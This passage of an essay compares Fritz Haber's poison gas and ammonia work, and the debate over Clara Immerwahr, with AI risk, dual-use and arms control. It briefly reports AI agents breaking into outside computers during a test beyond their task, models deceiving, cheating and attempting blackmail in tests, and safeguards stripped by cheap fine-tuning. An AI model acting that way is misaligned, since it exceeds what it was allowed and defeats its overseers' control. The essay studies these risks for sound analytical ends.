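Schummer reaches the same verdict through deontology, a group of ethical theories based on duties rather than results. Immanuel Kant held that people should follow only rules they could reasonably want everyone to follow. According to Schummer, nobody could reasonably want everyone to be free to do chemical weapons research, now and forever. He adds that morality is impartial, so a "moral duty to my nation" is a contradiction in terms. He also points out that feeling a duty proves nothing, since Heinrich Himmler called the extermination of the Jews a duty to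 the German people.

He is right about Himmler, but impartiality does not rule out every duty to one's country. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and anyone can want all parents to follow that rule. Similarly, one can want all citizens to help defend their own countries against attack. An impartial rule can therefore create a duty to one's country, but it also limits that duty. Haber had to allow French and British chemists whatever he allowed himself. If chemists everywhere may gas their countries' enemies, the result is what happened between 1915 and 1918, when both sides suffered and neither gained much. For that reason, Haber's appeal to duty fails Kant's test.

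Making poison gas differs from making explosive shells, which might seem to fail the same test, because the main European powers had already promised one another not to use poison. Everyone can want everyone else to keep a mutual ban like this, and Haber helped to break it. His indifference to the law was therefore a more serious fault than he admitted.

Two of Schummer's other replies fit Haber especially well. Schummer argues that a weapon's creators share responsibility for what it does, which weapons researchers often assign to its users. Haber had even less of an excuse, since he went to the front to supervise attacks. He also held that once an arms race had begun, every side had to keep up, though he had done more than almost anyone to start the one he was in. Schummer replies that only the people in an arms race, not the race itself, can bear moral responsibility.

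### The historians' reserve

Historians are often slower to condemn Haber. Friedrich, who works at the Berlin institute named after Haber, declines to judge him, citing the biographer Dietrich Stoltzenberg's remark that it was easy to condemn Haber but much harder to judge him soundly. Friedrich still calls the gas work one of the clearest breaches of both scientific ethics and international law. But he points out that the outrage over Ypres faded within months, as the Allies took up gas themselves. Lasting criticism began only in 1968, at a celebration of Haber's centenary in Karlsruhe, when student opposition to war was strong.

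Dunikowska and Turko warn against judging Haber by present standards or through the memory of the Holocaust. They write that even extreme nationalism counted as a virtue in his youth. This helps explain why he felt obliged to serve, but does less to excuse his choice of weapon. They also describe a European taboo against poison much older than Haber, and trace treaties on chemical warfare back to 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets. Critics of the attack at Ypres can therefore judge it by standards that Haber's contemporaries already knew.

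The disagreement extends to the institute's name. Schummer objects that naming an institute after Haber honours the whole man and holds him up as a model to young chemists. Friedrich explains that the scientists who proposed the name after the Second World War wanted to honour someone the Nazis had driven out. In April 1933 a new law required Haber to dismiss his Jewish staff. He resigned, writing that he chose people for their ability and character, whatever their race. Seven years earlier he had told American doctors that in Germany the citizens served the state. Haber did refuse a government order over the treatment of his colleagues, though he never refused one over gas.

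### Scientists who refused

Some scientists objected to chemical weapons at the time. Schummer singles out Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist and later Nobel laureate who opposed them during and after the war. TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* quotes a memorandum in which Staudinger wrote that chemists would in future have a duty to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology. His example is a good answer to the charge of anachronism, because he shared Haber's nationality, profession and era. But he worked in neutral Switzerland, where speaking out was easier than it would have been in Berlin.

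Albert Einstein, a pacifist, had an office at Haber's institute in 1914 and 1915. He later said that war could only be abolished, not made humane. But Friedrich has found no record that Einstein ever criticized his friend Haber's war work, although he must have known about it.

*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, posted on the forum LessWrong by 2013, gives examples from other fields. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson destroyed his unpublished work on turbulence after learning that the military wanted to use it to model the spread of poison gas. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is closer to Haber because he joined a weapons programme. He worked on the atomic bomb to deter Germany from using one, and left in 1944 when it became clear that Germany would not build it. Haber's justification for gas also depended on a prediction, that it would bring a quick victory, but he expanded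 the programme when the prediction failed.

### Clara Immerwahr

Popular accounts contrast Haber with his wife, Clara Immerwahr. In 1900 she became the first woman to earn a doctorate at the University of Breslau. She married Haber the next year and never resumed her research. In the usual story, she begged him to give up his work on gas, called it a "perversion of science" and killed herself in protest after Ypres. The University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, the Jewish Women's Archive's *Clara Immerwahr* and TU Freiberg's page all attribute some version of that phrase to her.

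Friedrich and Hoffmann, in *Clara Haber, nee Immerwahr (1870-1915)*, trace the phrase to Morris Goran's 1967 biography of Haber. Goran gave no source, and the words were apparently his own. In 1993 Gerit von Leitner published a popular book that presented Immerwahr as an outspoken pacifist, but Friedrich and Hoffmann found that von Leitner used sources selectively or gave none. Immerwahr left no note or diaries, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. Historians therefore depend on letters and the memories of people who knew her, many of whom spoke about her only some forty years later.

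Two of these recollections partly support the popular account. Her cousin Paul Krassa said that shortly before her death she had told his wife that she despaired at the gruesome effects of gas, which she had seen in animal tests. The physicist James Franck, who worked on gas under Haber, was sure that her husband's part in gas warfare had affected her. But Krassa thought there might have been other causes, and Franck said that Haber had tried very hard to reconcile his political and human views with hers. Franck meant this in Haber's favour, but it also implies that the couple disagreed.

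Other evidence suggests that Clara Haber's marriage contributed to her suicide. In 1909 she wrote to her former supervisor, Richard Abegg, that she had lost what her husband had gained in eight years. Two women in her circle wrote letters in 1915 indicating that she had complained of his neglect. Hermann Lütge, the institute's mechanic, said that on the night she died she found Haber with Charlotte Nathan, whom he later married. Lütge also said that she was proud of Haber's war work, and the head of her son's school recalled her coming to tell him about the success at Ypres.

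In January 1915 Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, replied to Setsuro Tamaru, a Japanese former colleague of Haber's who had written to her bitterly about the war. She said that she wanted to be useful to her country and knew too little about foreign affairs to answer him. She also described the laboratory accident that had killed her friend Otto Sackur the month before, when she had been among the first to reach him. Friedrich and Hoffmann conclude that many misfortunes combined to cause her death, and that the sources do not support the picture of her as a campaigning pacifist.

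Their evidence has weaknesses too. The letter to Tamaru was written three months before the attack at Ypres, and a letter sent abroad in wartime was a poor place to criticize the army. The head of the school was writing to console her son after Haber's death. An unhappy marriage also does not rule out horror at gas. Friedrich's later article lists the horrors of chemical warfare among the circumstances of her death, and Dunikowska and Turko believe that the couple's disagreement over gas brought their conflict to a crisis. Gas probably did distress her, but nobody has shown that she publicly opposed it or meant her death as a protest.

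### The couple in writing about AI

Dresp-Langley opens her article on AI weapons with Immerwahr's death, and writes that Haber's use of gas is believed to have prompted it. She cites Friedrich and Hoffmann when she introduces Immerwahr, although they doubt this account. She then turns to sentry guns that select their own targets, killer robots and swarms of armed drones. She objects mainly that nobody can be sure such weapons will spare civilians. She wants international law to restrict them and scientists to warn the public.

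That objection does not fit Ypres very well, because Haber aimed his gas at soldiers and, according to Friedrich, never expected anyone to use it on civilians. His decision to build the weapon is a closer parallel. Engineers who design an autonomous sentry gun know they are making a weapon, and they could borrow most of his defences. They might say it will protect their country's soldiers or end a war sooner, and that lawyers and commanders will decide how to use it. Haber's record is a reason to ask them what they would do once the enemy had the weapon too, and whether they would stop if the quick victory did not come.

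The LessWrong post lists Immerwahr, not Haber, among scientists who took responsibility for how people used science. Haber appears only as the husband she could not persuade. The post, published before Friedrich and Hoffmann's article, states as fact that she tried many times to make him give up the work. Its last section, on computing, warns that AI might seem harmless at first but end up doing great damage.

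The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, is a better example for that purpose because he put his reasons in writing. After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of an earlier paper. Wiener refused to help anyone who would use his work for military purposes, and sent his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly*. He admitted that the company could get the paper with enough effort, but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question. He later turned down General Electric because he thought automation would put people out of work.

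## Whether the comparison with AI capabilities is fair

People who write about AI compare it with the atomic bomb far more often than with anything Haber did. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies, among them nuclear weapons, electricity and fire, but not ammonia or poison gas. *Analysis of key AI analogies* covers seven prominent ones, including nuclear fission but nothing from chemistry. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Even Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, an essay on how prize-winning science can lead to weapons, cites Hiroshima but not Haber.

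Chemistry does come up in discussions of arms control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists chemicals that could be made into weapons or explosives among the technologies that AI policymakers might learn from. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes an open letter in which AI researchers wrote that most of them had no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists had no interest in building chemical weapons. This description of chemists is somewhat generous, since the American Chemical Society repeatedly urged its members to lobby in defence of chemical warfare, according to the Asimov Press essay on AI and poisons.

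Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, finds the nuclear comparison boring and compares AI to industrial chemistry instead in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024). Mustard gas stands for AI that is good only for destruction, which he thinks countries should agree never to release. Dynamite stands for a tool that works equally well as a weapon. Miller says Prussia used it in 1870 against a French army that had none because the paperwork for a licence was unfinished, and he concludes that the people who defend computer systems should have AI too. Leaded petrol stands for harm through neglect. General Motors knew that ethanol would also stop engines knocking but could not patent it, and the company dismissed a warning about lead from the physician Alice Hamilton in 1925.

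The essay never names Haber, although his career includes all three patterns. The gas programme was a weapons project from the start, ammonia served shell makers as well as farmers, and fertilizer pollutes rivers even when nobody intends harm. Miller's history of mustard gas also fits his first category less neatly than he suggests. Chemists made the gas several times in the nineteenth century but took little notice of it. It attracted attention in 1913, when a flask broke in a Berlin laboratory and the contents put an English chemist in hospital for two months, but someone still had to decide to use it in war.

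Miller asks which chemical a particular AI system resembles. This method works for a program that steers an armed drone, but a general-purpose model could fall under all three headings, depending on who is using it.

### Separating the useful from the harmful

Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. They find no such line in AI, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. The mathematician John von Neumann thought the same of technology in general, remarking in 1955 that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

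AI resembles Haber's ammonia in that the same capability can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Any ammonia that can fertilise wheat can also be turned into nitric acid for explosives, and a drug-discovery experiment published in 2022 showed that a model that can avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them. Chlorine gas was different, because Germany could have cancelled the gas programme without losing any bleach production. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) misses this difference when it traces weapons of mass destruction in general to research with peaceful aims. Some AI projects are like the gas programme, since an army could give up autonomous sentry guns without making any hospital's software worse.

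AI companies have one advantage over BASF, which could not track whether each ton of ammonia went into fertilizer or explosives. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every request and every answer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a separate program called a classifier that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. It lets the company withhold dangerous knowledge that the model may still contain, and on some models it adds nearly 5 per cent to running costs.

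Whether a company can separate the good uses of a model from the bad depends largely on whether it has kept control of the model. The separation stops working when other people have their own copy. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone with access to a model can remove its safeguards easily and cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous material.

### Skill, motive, an army and an industry

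Haber had rare skill, a patriotic motive, an army to release his gas and an industry to make it. Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to almost anyone. He argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. A person who could make a biological weapon is probably a highly trained scientist with a good career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the training. A model could give the loner that ability by guiding him through the work, much as technical support guides a customer. Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let one person do catastrophic damage, though he knows of none today.

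Haber had the training, career and self-discipline that Amodei expects to hold skilled scientists back, yet he built a weapon because his country honoured him for it. Amodei's separate warning about governments fits his case better. He writes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. Each of the around 1,000 scientists who worked on gas in Germany could have refused, whereas a government with sufficiently capable AI would not need their cooperation.

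Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people who want to kill may not use the ability AI gives them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, and preparing one might take months of patience. He considers this flimsy protection, because one person undeterred by these obstacles would be enough.

Researchers can test how much skill a model can supply. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience a set of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. About half the participants had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.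 The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

This result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei reports that Anthropic's own measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial is consistent with a doubling but is evidence against a tripling, at least for beginners doing this kind of work. The models in it are now well over a year old, so newer ones may help more.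 On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Computer crime gives more cause for worry. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and the agency saw no new capability in the tools. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals. In December the agency took a sharper tone in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive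 cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The trial and the crime reports are compatible because a cyberattack takes place in software, where a model can do much of the work itself, while growing cells takes practised manual skill. Gas warfare was closer to the laboratory work, since the hard part was making, transporting and releasing tons of poison. A chatbot can do some of the work of a criminal gang, but it would not have replaced the German army or chemical industry in Haber's time.

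### Ammonia has no aims

Ammonia does nothing until somebody uses it, so Haber's story can illustrate misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a technology to cause harm, and unintended damage such as nitrogen pollution. It has no counterpart to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Analysis of key AI analogies* raises the same problem with comparing AI to electricity, which has no goals, whereas AI companies are building agents that carry out long tasks with increasing independence. For example, an agent taking a cybersecurity test might break into an outside company's computers to look for the answers, though nobody asked it to.

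Amodei doesn't think AI systems are bound to seek power, and he distrusts attempts to prove from first principles that they are. But he says training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that developers have seen models deceive, cheat and attempt blackmail in tests. If a very capable system persistently behaved this way, it could be dangerous even without a malicious user.

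Some writers think the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters little. Miller puts an AI that kills because someone ordered it to in the same category as one that kills for its own reasons, since the gas is equally deadly whoever releases it. Nielsen argues that the real issue is how much power a system gives its user or itself. They are right about how bad the harm could be, but the distinction matters for preventing it. A ban on gas warfare keeps chlorine in its cylinder if everyone obeys, whereas a misaligned system could do harm even if everyone involved had followed the rules.

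Nielsen's argument does show why obedience is not enough. An extremely capable system that did exactly as it was told could do terrible harm if a cult or an aggressive state controlled it. Haber is a better comparison than ammonia because he was a highly able expert who did harm by serving his government's aims so well.

### How much difference one person made

By 1918 the ammonia synthesis had mostly been used to make explosives, and German farmers were desperately short of fertilizer. *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit*, a history from KIT, the Karlsruhe institution where Haber discovered the process, links the shortage and the resulting crop failures to about 800,000 deaths from malnutrition. Most of the food grown with synthetic ammonia came later, so anyone who weighed the good and harm in 1918 would have reached a very different answer from someone doing so today. People who judge AI in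 2026 may be just as early.

There is another problem with crediting Haber for everyone the process now feeds. Several other chemists were looking for it, so his own contribution is only the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without him:

Haber's contribution = ammonia made with him − ammonia others would have made without him

Suppose a rival would have found the process ten years later, so that mass production began in 1923 instead of 1913, and output then quickly caught up. Haber gets credit for all the ammonia made before 1923, because the rival would have made none by then. Once the rival's output would have caught up, Haber contributes nothing further, however many people the process feeds. His contribution is ten years of earlier supply. For more than four of those years, most of the ammonia went into wartime munitions, which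 leaves less than six years of fertilizer. His contribution would be much larger if the rival's industry were still ten years behind today.

The same calculation does little to reduce the harm attributed to Haber from explosives, because the whole war falls within the ten-year delay. Without him, Germany would have had no ammonia from his process during the war, though it could have made some nitrates by more expensive methods. Allowing for rivals therefore removes most of the benefit people usually credit him with but leaves most of the wartime damage. If the delay had been only a few months, his contribution to both the benefit and the damage would be small.

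The counterfactual is harder to guess for poison gas. Falkenhayn already wanted a lethal agent, and any competent chemist could have suggested chlorine. Friedrich notes that the Allies had a potent chemical arsenal of their own within months of Ypres. That proves they could make gas, but they were responding to Haber's attack and might not have started without it. Haber added about six months of gas warfare if another German would have proposed chlorine six months later, and all of it if nobody would have. This calculation measures how much difference Haber made, but he is no less to blame if someone else would have done the same.

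AI developers who say that others would build the same system anyway also rely on a counterfactual, and they have to apply it to the benefits as well as the harms. If their rivals are a year behind, they can claim credit for cures arriving a year earlier, but not for every cure the technology produces. They must also answer for harm arriving a year earlier, and an irreversible disaster in that year would count in full, as the shells do for Haber. Their work may also make competitors move faster, as the gas attack at Ypres did with the Allies.

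AI developers can argue that they might build the system more safely than a rival would, an argument Haber could not make when he proposed chlorine. Amodei says that not every company uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and that companies are tempted to drop them because of the cost. Building the system before a careless competitor does could be worthwhile, but much of the benefit would disappear if the competitor released a similar model without safeguards a few months later.

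### What inspectors could count

Miller writes that the world outlawed chemical weapons in 1925, only eight years after mustard gas reached the front, but the Geneva Protocol of that year banned only their use in war, not their manufacture or storage. Many countries reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States did not ratify the agreement until 1975. Italy had joined before it used gas in Ethiopia, and Iraq had joined before it used gas against Iran.

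The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, also bans making and possessing chemical weapons. It does this without closing the chlorine industry because it defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and keeps only types and quantities that make sense for that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine that an army may not put in a bomb. Ammonia remains on sale under the same rule. The convention would have banned Haber's gas attack at Ypres, but because it covers only harm from a chemical's toxic effects, it would not have stopped Germany from turning ammonia into explosives, which killed more people.

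Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for, so they look for evidence of its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists. Mustard gas is on the strictest because it has almost no peaceful use, and countries may keep only very small amounts. Phosgene, which manufacturers use in bulk to make plastics, is on the loosest. Companies that make more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and inspectors can visit to check the plant and its records against the declaration. Chlorine is on none of the lists because so many industries need it. In 2023, international investigators working under the convention found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. The convention prohibits such attacks, but checking quantities of chemicals could not have revealed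 this one in advance.

Software is harder to keep track of than chlorine. If someone steals a ton of chlorine, the owner is a ton short, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count the declared copies but would learn nothing about the others. They also couldn't tell from examining a copy whether its owner meant to design medicines or poisons.

Several of the studies that Hatz reviews therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips needed to train the most capable models. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. One study concludes that monitoring them could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as nuclear agreements that have worked. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them does much less good after someone has released a finished model. The number of chips in a building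 also shows how much computing its owner can do but not what the computing is for, just as a chlorine plant's capacity doesn't show who buys the gas.

Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict how countries use AI than what AI they have. They cite a Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet ships from dangerous manoeuvres near each other, and a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. A similar promise about AI would, like the Geneva Protocol, ban a use without requiring anyone to count copies of a model. It would also share the Protocol's weakness of depending on governments to keep their word, and it would not bind criminals who download open models. Amodei is sceptical of most international agreements on AI but sees some chance of one against its use for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have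 them.
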